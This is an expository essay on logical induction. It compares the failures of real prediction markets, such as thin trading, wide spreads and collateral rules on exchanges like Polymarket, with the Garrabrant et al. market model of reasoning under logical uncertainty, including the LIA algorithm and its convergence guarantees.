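# What the failures of real prediction markets imply for market models of reasoning

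## Prediction markets and reasoners modelled as markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on an uncertain event, such as an election result or an official's resignation. Those who think the event likely buy, those who think it unlikely sell, and onlookers read the price as a forecast. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. The theory treats those probabilities as prices in a market. Real prediction markets fail in ways that economists know well, and if good reasoning resembles a market, it might fail in those ways too.

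### Shares, prices and short sales

The simplest contract on a prediction market, here called a share, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Settlement is when a judge rules on whether the event happened and shares either pay out or become worthless.

Suppose a share that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents. Someone who gives the event a 70 per cent chance expects 70 cents from the share on average, so gains by buying. Someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance gains by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and the price at which they balance is the market's estimate of the probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) say in *Prediction Markets* that this reading requires traders to be risk-neutral, which means that they care only about how much money they make on average. They find this assumption reasonable for the small sums that people usually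 stake on such markets. It fails when the event itself changes how badly people need money. A share that pays out in a depression is a kind of insurance, so a worried buyer might pay 15 cents for it while putting the chance at 10 per cent.

In one of their cases, from the summer of 2003, the exchange Tradesports listed a contract that would pay $100 if John Poindexter, a senior official at the US defence research agency DARPA, was out of office by the end of August. It first traded at around 40. On 31 July the price jumped to about 80 within minutes of the first reports that he would resign, hours before the news became widely known. The reports gave no firm date, and the price fell back towards 50 in early August. It rose to 96 after Poindexter's letter of resignation on 12 August. The wider record is also respectable. In the week before each of four US presidential elections, the Iowa Electronic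 Markets missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup poll.

A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it without owning it. This is called a short sale, and because the seller owes the buyer $1 if the event happens, exchanges require collateral. Under the rules in Polymarket's *Collateral and Margin*, a short seller must have the full $1 set aside for every share sold. Someone who shorts 100 shares at 60 cents receives $60 and needs $100 in reserve, so the other $40 must be their own money. They lose that $40 if the event happens and gain $60 if it doesn't. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* describes the same arrangement from the customer's side, where prices run from 1 to 99 cents and nobody can end up in debt to the exchange.

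Short selling a share at 60 cents with full collateral is equivalent to buying, for 40 cents, a share that pays out if the event does not happen. *Market Logic I*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about markets as models of reasoning, therefore treats short selling as the market's version of "not". In its example, Alice has 70 cents and wants to buy, Bob has 30 cents and wants to sell short, and a market maker (a party that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade) sets the price at 70 cents. Alice buys one share. Bob sells one for 70 cents, which, with his own 30 cents, gives him the dollar he needs as collateral. If the price falls to 50 cents, the market maker gains 20 cents on Alice's trade and loses 20 cents on Bob's. The two positions cancel at every price, so the market maker runs no risk.

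### Why model a reasoner this way

Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a market as though it were one person with expectations, and they warn that this is a figure of speech. Logical induction, conversely, describes one reasoner as though it were a market. This approach is meant to address a gap in ordinary probability theory.

Someone guessing a computer's output may be unsure because the input depends on a coin toss that nobody saw. They may also know that the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, but not have done the calculation. Settling the first uncertainty takes an observation, while the second needs only more thinking. The second kind, uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, is called logical uncertainty, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability axioms rule it out. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7,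 and suppose that φ is true. Then "1+1=2" implies φ, because in standard logic anything implies a truth. If A implies B, the axioms require the probability of B to be at least that of A, so a reasoner who obeys them must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2.

The same is true of every theorem, however long its proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and no person or machine with finite time can meet it. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out this problem in 1950. Several later writers proposed suspending the rule about implication until somebody has proved the implication. This is sensible but incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the probability should be in the meantime.

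*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives a practical example of this problem, in which computer programs that can read one another's code must decide whether to cooperate. A program might search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, run out of time, and still have to act. It would then need a probability that the opponent cooperates, strictly between 0 and 1, that improves as the proof search goes on. The survey offers logical induction as one way to supply it.

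### The Dutch book argument and its weakening

The Dutch book argument, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, gives a reason not to dismiss the axioms as too strict for limited reasoners. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by the bettor's own probabilities, which together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example in which someone believes a sentence S to degree 0.51 and also believes not-S to degree 0.51. This person will pay 51 cents for a share in each, $1.02 in all, and exactly one of the shares will pay $1, so they are certain to lose two cents. A bettor is open to a Dutch book exactly when their probabilities violate the axioms, which is supposed to show that a rational person's probabilities satisfy them.

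The argument applies equally to a reasoner who simply doesn't know a logical fact. A reasoner who gives an unproved theorem a probability of 90 per cent will sell a share in it for 91 cents. Because the theorem is true, the share must pay $1, and the reasoner is sure to lose 9 cents. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookie can do this by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

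Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, thinks such a reasoner is not irrational. Pettigrew gives the example of a first-year student filling in a truth table for Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true in all four rows. The student starts out less than certain of the formula and grows more confident with each row, and it would be absurd to call this a failure of reason. Pettigrew follows Ian Hacking, who in 1967 traced the difficulty to the words "whatever happens". A sure loss is a loss in every possible world, so whether a loss is sure depends on which worlds count as possible. The student is open to a Dutch book if only logically possible worlds count. But the loss is not sure if one also counts the worlds that the student has not yet ruled out by experience or reasoning, which Pettigrew calls personally possible, because until the table is complete these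 include a world in which the formula is false.

*Logical Induction* also judges gains and losses by the worlds not yet ruled out at the time, but it relaxes the Dutch book argument further. It excludes bookies with unlimited mathematical knowledge and considers only betting strategies that a computer can work out reasonably fast. It also allows limited losses, whether of 9 cents or a million dollars. A reasoner fails only if one of these strategies can win without limit against it while risking a limited sum.

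### The definitions

To formalize this, Garrabrant and colleagues divide time into days. They define a market as a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of some formal language a price between 0 and 1. A share of a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner acts as market maker and must buy or sell any number of shares at the listed prices.

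A *deductive process* plays the part of the judge. It is a computable procedure that reveals a finite set of sentences each day and never takes one back. On day n, the standard example reveals every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example would be a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

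A *plausible world* on day n is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that makes everything revealed so far true and respects the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". If the process has revealed nothing that bears on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then the conjecture is true in some plausible worlds and false in others. The set of plausible worlds shrinks as proofs come in. These worlds are similar to Pettigrew's but more restricted. Peirce's Law is true in all of them from day 1, because no assignment that respects the rule for "if" can make it false. The logic student is protected here because a temporary mistake can lose them only a limited amount.

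A *trader* is a rule that produces a list of purchases and sales for each day. The list may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can cause only a tiny change in the amounts traded. Continuity is required because of sentences such as "this sentence is true exactly if its price today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy this sentence below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, the reasoner would have no safe price to quote. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

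The paper gives an example of a trader that, on one day, buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The net outlay is $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the deductive process has revealed that 1+1=2, the four shares are worth $4 in every plausible world, and the trader owes nothing on the three shares it sold. The trader is $1.53 ahead if Goldbach's conjecture is false, but only 53 cents ahead if it is true, because it then owes $1 on the share it sold. While the process has revealed nothing about the conjecture, both figures remain possible, and the definition that follows takes account of all such figures.

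A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Unlike a customer of Kalshi or Polymarket, the trader posts no collateral and may run up any debt. The lower bound takes the place of collateral by disqualifying, after the fact, any trader whose possible debts have no limit. For example, a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss can expect to come out ahead eventually, but this doesn't count as exploitation because the debts along the way could be arbitrarily large.

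A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and any such market is called a *logical inductor*. A trader is efficiently computable if a computer can work out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that stays below some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. The polynomial limit is chosen for convenience, and according to Garrabrant and colleagues, a stricter limit would give inductors that run faster but are less capable.

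### A market that keeps "1+1=2" at 50 cents

The paper gives the example of a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader who buys one share each day. Suppose the deductive process reveals the sentence on day 100. Until then, the sentence is false in some plausible world, so the trader could lose everything paid so far.

| Day | Shares bought so far | Paid so far | Net worth in the worst plausible world | Net worth in the best plausible world |
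|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 99 | 99 | $49.50 | −$49.50 | +$49.50 |
| 100 | 100 | $50 | +$50 | +$50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500 | +$500 | +$500 |

Each day from day 100 on, the reasoner sells for 50 cents a contract on which it must pay out a dollar, so it loses 50 cents a day forever. The trader's gains therefore grow without limit, though it never has as much as $50 at risk. Because any computer can follow this strategy, the market is not a logical inductor.

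If the market had kept its absurd price for a million days and then moved to $1, this trader would not, by definition, have exploited it, because the trader's profit would never exceed $500,000. A reasoner can therefore be wrong about 1+1=2 for a very long time and still meet the criterion.

Exploitation does not depend on settlement either. Let φ and ψ be two sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, although they do prove that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process reveals "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. On a real exchange the trader would never receive this money, because neither sentence will ever be settled, but the definition counts the gain at once. A market that kept offering those prices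 would therefore fail the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call the picture of a market maker who pays up on proven sentences "illustrative but incomplete".

### A criterion and an algorithm

The logical induction criterion is a property of a sequence of prices. Its traders are hypothetical, so nobody has to place an order, and the definition has no counterpart to the amount of money in the market or the number of people in it. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. They do so by constructing an algorithm that simulates a growing collection of traders and sets prices at which the traders' combined orders can make almost no profit. In this algorithm, traders do place orders, and their orders affect prices. The algorithm is one of many ways to meet the criterion, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical.

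So a claim about "the market" in logical induction can be about the criterion or about a particular algorithm. Whatever follows from the criterion holds for all logical inductors, including any that someone might build without simulating trades. Facts about how much money each trader has, or whose order moves a price, hold at most for a particular algorithm.

The failures of real markets are mostly of the latter sort, since they depend on who trades and how much money they have. In a thin market, which has little trading, a small order moves the price a long way, and a distant settlement date keeps money out. Richer traders influence prices more, whether or not they are right. Bets on unlikely outcomes, called longshots, tend to cost more than the frequency of those outcomes justifies. A manipulator with enough money can push a price to a false level by accepting losses. When all the traders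 are well informed, each has reason to distrust offers from the others, and trading may stop. When someone will act on the price, the price can change the outcome it is meant to forecast.

Whether a logical inductor shares one of these defects depends on whether the cause is present in its construction, whether a theorem excludes the effect, and, if so, by when. The literature on logical induction seldom addresses these questions, so most of the answers must be derived from its definitions and theorems. A cause may be absent, as when a market maker that is obliged to trade removes the need to find a willing partner. It may also be present but harmless, because prices distorted in that way would let some efficiently computable trader make unlimited profits, which the logical induction criterion rules out. The question of timing is easy to overlook and often the hardest to answer. Garrabrant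 and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, to any values, still leaves a logical inductor. The criterion alone therefore cannot guarantee that a given price will be right by a particular day. Any such guarantee must come from the details of a specific algorithm.

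## How a logical inductor sets prices and what it guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues call their market-simulating algorithm LIA, for "logical induction algorithm", and build it from three subroutines. Budgeter limits what each trader can lose, TradingFirm adds up the traders' orders, and MarketMaker searches for the prices.

### Listing the traders and limiting their losses

The logical induction criterion covers all efficiently computable traders, so the algorithm needs a list that includes every one of them. Because no general method can tell whether a given program always finishes in polynomial time, LIA lists pairs, each made up of a program and a polynomial. To find trader k's strategy for day n, it runs the k-th program on the input n for as many steps as the k-th polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid strategy in time, the trader uses it. Otherwise, the trader does not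 trade that day. Every pair is then an efficiently computable trader, and every efficiently computable trader appears at least once. Trader k may not trade before day k, which keeps the number of active traders finite each day.

Most of these programs are useless, and some would run up enormous debts. Budgeter takes a trader and a whole number of dollars b, and returns a version of the trader that never falls below −b in any plausible world. Before each trade it works out what the trader has left in every plausible world, which is b plus the value there of all past trades. If the new trade would lose more than that in some plausible world, Budgeter shrinks the trade until it just fits. Writing W(T) for the value of today's trade T in world W, and W(past) for the value of the earlier trades, it multiplies T by the smallest value that

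1 / max(1, −W(T) / (b + W(past)))

takes in any plausible world.

Suppose a new trader with a budget of $1 orders ten shares of Goldbach's conjecture at 50 cents each. It would lose $5 if the conjecture is false, so Budgeter cuts the order to a fifth, or two shares. If the deductive process has already revealed "1+1=2", the trader can buy ten shares of that sentence at 50 cents each, because they would not lose money in any world that is still plausible. It can also buy any number of pairs, each made up of one share in Goldbach's conjecture and one in its negation, at 90 cents a pair, since exactly one share in each pair pays $1.

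Budgeter also cancels all of a trader's later trades if its original orders, before any shrinking, would have taken it to −b or lower in a world that was plausible at the time. The Goldbach trader's original order would have taken it to −$5, so this version of the trader keeps its two shares and never trades again, even if somebody proves the conjecture the next day. The proof that the market can't be exploited still holds, because LIA runs every trader with every possible budget. A trader that exploits the market has, by definition, a limit on its losses, and with a budget above that limit it trades exactly as it would without Budgeter.

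### Adding the traders together

TradingFirm combines all these budgeted traders into one. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds up the results. Trader 1 with a $1 budget gets a weight of 1/4, and trader 3 with a $2 budget gets 1/32. The weights add up to 1. Budgets have no upper limit, so the sum has infinitely many terms, but LIA can compute a limit on what each trader could have lost so far. A trader's copies with budgets above that limit all behave alike, so TradingFirm can combine them into a single term.

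A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, and the firm bears only 2^(−k−b) of that loss. Adding b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b gives 2, so this market never has more than $2 at risk, even though it has infinitely many participants.

The firm's orders include those of trader k with budget b, scaled by 2^(−k−b). If that trader could win without limit, so could the scaled orders, and the rest of the firm could lose at most $2. So the firm exploits any sequence of prices that an efficiently computable trader exploits, and the algorithm only has to defeat the firm to defeat every trader on the list.

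### Finding the prices

MarketMaker receives the firm's order for the day as a function that gives the number of shares of each sentence the firm would buy or sell at any given prices. To show that safe prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues consider a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. They admit that adding shares to dollars is strange, but it works. If the result is below $0, the rule sets the price to $0, and if it is above $1, the rule sets the price to $1.

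The prices of the finitely many sentences in the firm's order can be pictured as a point in a cube, with one dimension for each sentence. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous function from this cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, for each sentence, the firm either doesn't trade it, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0. Nobody can gain by paying $1 for a share that pays at most $1, or by giving shares away, so the firm cannot gain at these prices in any world, plausible or not.

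A computer may be unable to write down the fixed point exactly, so MarketMaker tries sets of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The search always succeeds because there are rational prices arbitrarily close to the fixed point and the firm's gain changes continuously with the prices. The permitted gains are 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and so on, so their total never reaches a dollar. The firm therefore does not exploit the prices, and neither does any trader on the list, which completes the proof that LIA is a logical inductor.

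An older version of this idea handles a single sentence. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018; first circulated in 2005) describes a game in which a player called Skeptic tests a player called Forecaster by betting. In each round Skeptic announces a continuous function S, where S(p) is the bet at forecast p. Forecaster then announces p, the outcome y turns out to be 0 or 1, and Skeptic's capital changes by S(p) × (y − p). Forecaster can always stop this capital from growing. If S is zero at some p, Forecaster announces that p. Otherwise, because S is continuous, it is either positive everywhere, in which case Forecaster announces 1, or negative everywhere, in which case Forecaster announces 0. MarketMaker does the same for many sentences at once. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys later algorithms of this kind, which make predictions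 by correcting past mistakes.

Forecasts made this way are only as good as the bets they are tested against. Vovk and colleagues show that a Skeptic who tests only whether the forecasts are too low on average always buys, and Forecaster then forecasts 1 every time. If Skeptic also tests whether they are too high on average, Forecaster can still pass using only zeros and ones. The total error always stays within 1, but the forecasts are useless. Better tests check the forecasts separately at each level, so that events forecast at about 30 per cent must happen about 30 per cent of the time. With such tests, the forecasts for 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which closely follows the frequency of heads so far. MarketMaker would likewise set bad prices if the firm it faced made bad trades. LIA's prices are sensible in the long run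 because its list includes every efficiently computable trader.

### Why orders must change continuously with prices

Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous functions. The trader described earlier buys the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. If it trades one share, it gains at least 50 cents from the reasoner at any price. With this trader, MarketMaker's adjustment rule is discontinuous and has no fixed point, because it moves every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0.

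A continuous trader can come close to this strategy. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, buy steadily less as the price rises to 50 cents, where it buys nothing, and then sell steadily more, up to one share at 51 cents. MarketMaker can then set the price at exactly 50 cents. The sentence is false at that price, so its shares are worthless and anyone who sold them would profit. But a continuous trader that sold a whole share at 50 cents would have to sell almost a whole share at a slightly lower price, where the sentence is true.

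The list also contains traders that switch from buying to selling within a tenth of a cent, or a thousandth. As they join, they push the price ever closer to 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every logical inductor and any threshold strictly between 0 and $1. If the n-th sentence in a series says "my price on day n is below 80 cents", the prices of these sentences on their respective days converge to 80 cents. The proportion of them that are true also keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80 per cent. The price is so near the threshold that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on.

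Continuity therefore protects the reasoner by limiting the tests its forecasts must pass. Vovk and colleagues say so explicitly when discussing a counterexample from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which the outcome is 1 exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. All forecasts below 0.5 are then too low and all the others too high, so every forecaster fails a test that separates the two groups sharply. Defensive forecasts approach 0.5 in this situation, and an observer who can read them only with finite precision cannot detect the failure, although one who could read them exactly would.

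### A market with two traders

Suppose the firm has two traders with equal weights, and both trade a single sentence. At price p, trader A buys 0.8 − p shares and trader B buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means a sale. One can think of A as giving the sentence a probability of 80 per cent and B as giving it 30 per cent.

| Price | A's order | B's order | Combined order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | buys 0.50 | none | buys 0.50 |
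| 55 cents | buys 0.25 | sells 0.25 | none |
| 80 cents | none | sells 0.50 | sells 0.50 |

The combined order is 1.1 − 2p, which is zero at 55 cents. At that price B in effect sells A a quarter of a share for 13.75 cents. A gains 11.25 cents from B if the sentence is true and loses 13.75 cents to B if it is false, so the firm as a whole breaks even either way.

If A trades nine times as heavily, the combined order is 9 × (0.8 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 7.5 − 10p, and the price is 75 cents. Here the price is the average of the two traders' probabilities, weighted by how heavily each trades. Orders that vary differently with price may not determine a single price. For example, suppose A buys one share at any price up to 79 cents, tapering to nothing at 80, while B sells one share at any price from 31 cents up, tapering to nothing at 30. Their orders then cancel at every price from 31 to 79 cents.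 MarketMaker takes the first acceptable price it finds, so the price depends on the order in which the programmer happened to list the rational numbers.

The permitted gain of 2^(−n) dollars on day n also allows some leeway in the price, especially early on. If 1.1 − 2p were the firm's whole order on day 1, when the permitted gain is 50 cents, any price from about 23 to 84 cents would do. By day 10, the price would have to be within about a tenth of a cent of 55 cents. New traders gain influence only gradually for the same reason. On day k, all the copies of trader k together have a weight of 2^(−k), so their order for one share can gain at most 2^(−k) dollars. That is exactly the permitted gain for the day, so MarketMaker can set prices without taking the new trader into account at all.

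### How long a mistake can last

Garrabrant and colleagues put no figure on how long LIA can misprice something, but a limit follows from their Lemmas 5.1.3, 5.2.2 and 5.3.3. Let G be the net worth, in some plausible world, of trader k with budget b. The firm's share of this is 2^(−k−b) × G. The other traders cannot reduce the firm's net worth by more than $2, and MarketMaker never lets it exceed $1. Therefore 2^(−k−b) × G − 2 is at most 1, and

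G ≤ 3 × 2^(k+b).

No trader in LIA can gain more than this limit. If a trader profits from a recurring mistake in the prices, the mistake must stop, or at least become less profitable, before the trader's winnings pass the limit. The table gives the limit for a trader with a budget of $1 that earns one cent in every round.

| Trader's place on the list (k) | Most it can gain | Rounds at one cent each |
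|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 1,200 |
| 10 | $6,144 | 614,400 |
| 50 | $6.8 × 10^15 | 6.8 × 10^17 |
| 100 | $7.6 × 10^30 | 7.6 × 10^32 |

At a billion rounds a second, 7.6 × 10^32 rounds would take more than a million times the age of the universe. Place 100 is also very early in the list. If the list orders programs by length, more than a million shorter programs precede any 20-bit program, and the limit for such a trader has over 300,000 digits. A larger budget also raises the limit, which doubles with each additional dollar.

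But these figures are upper limits for a trader whose profit stays at one cent a round. A trader that reinvests its winnings might correct the same mistake much sooner, because Budgeter lets a trader stake its gains as well as its original budget. If trader 100 starts with $1 and increases its wealth by 1 per cent a round, with each bet settled before the next, it reaches the limit of $7.6 × 10^30 after about 7,150 rounds. Each later place on the list adds only about 70 rounds, so a trader in the millionth place would need about 70 million rounds.

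The correction is even faster once the deductive process has revealed a sentence, because buying it then carries no risk. A trader can buy 2^n shares on day n, which is an easy order to write because 2^n has only n + 1 binary digits. If this is trader 100, with a budget of $1, the limit on its gains implies that the price on day n is at most 3 × 2^(101−n) dollars below $1. By day 110 the gap is less than a cent. LIA could therefore misprice "1+1=2" for a long time only if every trader able to correct it came late in the list.

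So how long a mistake lasts depends mainly on where the right trader is in the list and how fast that trader can safely increase its stakes. The trader's position depends on the programmer's arbitrary choice of list. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this choice leaves even LIA's running time undetermined.

### What every logical inductor guarantees

The limits on money apply only to LIA. The criterion itself guarantees that, for every logical inductor, the price of each sentence converges to a single value, even if nobody will ever prove or refute the sentence.

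The proof that prices converge is a version of "buy low, sell high". Suppose the price of some sentence never settled down. Then there would be two levels, say 40 and 60 cents, such that the price fell below the lower and rose above the higher infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time the price fell below 40 cents, sell it when the price next passed 60, and gain at least 20 cents each time. This trader would exploit the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor, so the price must settle down.

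Two details complicate the argument. The trader must act continuously, so it starts buying just below 45 cents and has bought all it wants by 40. It starts selling just above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. It must also limit its risk. A trader that bought and sold 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would profit on each batch, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share. It buys at least 5 cents below the midpoint of 50 cents and sells at least 5 cents above it, which means that

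cash ≥ −$0.50 + $0.05 × (total number of shares bought and sold).

If the price kept swinging between the two levels, the total number of shares and the cash would both grow without limit. The trader would never be down by more than 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the prices are coherent in the limit. The prices of provable sentences approach $1 and those of refutable sentences approach $0. If two sentences cannot both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. The defects that come from not yet knowing all the consequences of the axioms eventually disappear, sentence by sentence.

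A reasoner could meet these conditions just by waiting for each proof and then setting the price to $1, but a logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of provable sentences that a computer can write down efficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. In one of their examples, a computer program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. If this can be proved for each input separately, a logical inductor learns to expect one of those outputs on the n-th input by about day n, even when running the program on that input would take far longer.

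If the price of φₙ on day n were too low infinitely often, a trader could buy φₙ on those days and wait for the proof, holding no more than one share in total of sentences it didn't yet know to be proved. Each purchase would eventually yield a profit, so the trader could exploit the market.

The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" on day n must add up to nearly $1 for large n, even if the individual claims remain hard to judge. If the sum kept exceeding $1 by some fixed amount, a trader could profit by selling one share of each, because it would have to pay out on exactly one of them, no matter which. Other theorems concern the calibration of prices and rule out limiting prices of $0 or $1 for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

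### What the criterion leaves open

All these results describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. None gives a day by which prices will have the property it describes. The criterion cannot supply one, because a market that satisfies it will still satisfy it if prices are changed on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on the 23rd day.

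The theorem can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a trader exploits the altered prices. We can then write a new trader whose program contains the finitely many altered prices. It does nothing until the alterations are over, then makes the same trades the old trader would make given the altered prices. Its gains differ from the old trader's only by the finite amount the old trader won or lost before that point, so the new trader exploits the original prices. This is impossible if the original prices came from a logical inductor.

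Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor has a computable formula that takes any provable sentence and a margin of error and gives a day after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of $1. Suppose there were such a formula. For each provable sentence, it would give one day after which the price stays above 99 cents, another after which it stays above 99.9 cents, and so on. One could then test whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day on which the price fails to stay above one of these limits when it should. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to something less than $1, so the second search succeeds. Either way, the test ends with the right answer. But no such test can exist for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic, so the formula can't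 exist either.

This does not conflict with the rapid correction of "1+1=2" in LIA, because that calculation starts after the deductive process has revealed the sentence. In general, nobody can compute in advance whether or when the deductive process will reveal a given sentence.

The difficulty also arises outside market models. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, ask how computable a coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic can be. They find such assignments that are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can output a series of guesses that converges to each probability. They conclude that their approach can do no better. The program's user does not know at any finite stage how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless in practice: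 "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile." They contrast this case with large-sample statistics, where scientists trust a method that is exact only in the limit because they know roughly how fast it converges.

The limiting prices of a logical inductor are computable in this sense, so the criticism applies to them. It applies less directly to the theorems about patterns, which concern the prices on day n rather than in the limit. But those theorems also give no date by which a pattern will have been learned, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their convergence bounds as poor.

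A guarantee weaker than a date may still be available. The buy-low-sell-high argument also proves that martingales converge. A martingale is a sequence that behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. According to *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024), it is generally impossible to compute how fast a martingale converges without extra assumptions, but one can compute a "metastable rate". This is an upper bound on the wait for a stretch of any chosen length in which the sequence changes very little, though larger changes may follow.

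The limit on gains in LIA similarly limits how often a price can swing widely. Each time a price goes from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, the one-share trader earns at least 10 cents. If that trader has place k and a budget of $1, the price can make at most about 30 × 2^(k+1) of these swings after the trader has joined. One can therefore compute a limit on the number of times LIA's price for a given sentence will swing this much, but not the day of the last swing.

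### Can every logical inductor be described as a market?

LIA shows that a market of simulated traders can produce a logical inductor. John Wentworth's essay *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019) argues the converse, that every logical inductor, however it works inside, has the same prices as some market of traders.

Wentworth starts with a series of prices and a single trader T that cannot exploit them. A second trader, M, takes the other side of every trade T makes, so their orders cancel at the given prices, as in a real market where every buyer needs a seller. This would work for any prices if M could lose money forever, so the argument depends on budgets. M loses whatever T gains. Since T cannot exploit the prices, T's gains have an upper limit, and M can cover its losses with a finite budget. If T could exploit the prices, M would eventually go broke. The essay extends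 the argument to all efficiently computable traders at once, with M taking the other side of their combined orders, provided their budgets have a finite total.

That condition does not seem quite enough. Each trader's gains are limited, but infinitely many traders' gains can still add up to an infinite loss for M. In LIA the market maker prevents this by limiting the gains of the whole firm, but the criterion only limits each trader separately. This is easy to fix by scaling down each trader's orders, more for traders with larger possible gains, so that the total is finite. The scaling weights then depend on the logical inductor and may be impossible to compute.

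If M takes the other side of T's orders at every price, then every price balances supply and demand, and this condition does not single out the given prices. M can single them out by placing an additional order that buys below the given price, sells above it and is zero exactly at it. The additional order costs M nothing, because it never leads to a trade at the given price. But placing this order requires knowing the prices in advance, so it is unclear in what sense the market produces them.

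A comment under the essay points out that LIA is not a market in this sense, because the firm trades against the market maker, with no trader on the other side. Wentworth says there may be ways to implement a logical inductor without simulating a market. The result therefore gives a market description of a reasoner built in a completely different way, but one has to construct M from the reasoner's prices. If M is rich or trades heavily in some sentence, it does so because of the prices, so this doesn't explain them.

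## Thin trading and slow settlement

Traders in a logical inductor don't need to find someone to trade with, because the reasoner must buy or sell at the listed prices. On most real exchanges, every buyer needs a seller, and few people trade on many of the questions.

### When buyers must find sellers

Polymarket, the Iowa Electronic Markets and most other large prediction markets keep an order book. People post offers to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price, and the offers stay open until somebody accepts them. In an example from Qin and Yang's *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), Alice orders $100 worth of shares and gets $60 worth from Bob's offer and $40 worth from Carol's.

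Suppose a question has only three offers. Bob will sell 20 shares at 55 cents, Carol will sell 20 at 70 cents, and Dan will buy 20 at 35 cents. Someone who wants 40 shares pays 55 cents each for Bob's and 70 cents each for Carol's, so $25 is enough to move the latest price from 55 to 70 cents. Before that purchase, an onlooker could not tell whether the market's estimate was 35 per cent, 55 per cent or something in between. Anyone whose estimate lay in that range had no reason to trade. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell is called the spread. When it is wide, news can change everyone's estimate substantially without causing a trade, so the latest price becomes out of date.

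### How thin the markets are, and whether it matters

Polymarket's customers traded $28.41 billion in about 623,000 markets between January 2024 and March 2026, according to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026). That averages about $46,000 a market, but trading was very uneven. The paper's figures imply that the busiest 1,000 markets, about one in 600, accounted for roughly a third of the money traded. Two contracts on the 2024 presidential election together accounted for $1.26 billion. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the analysis *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* excluded every market that lasted less than a week or drew fewer than three traders, which removed around a third of them.

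Even a busy market can depend on a few people to post offers. Qin and Yang find that 1 per cent of the accounts that post offers on Polymarket supply 84.1 per cent of the volume traded against such offers.

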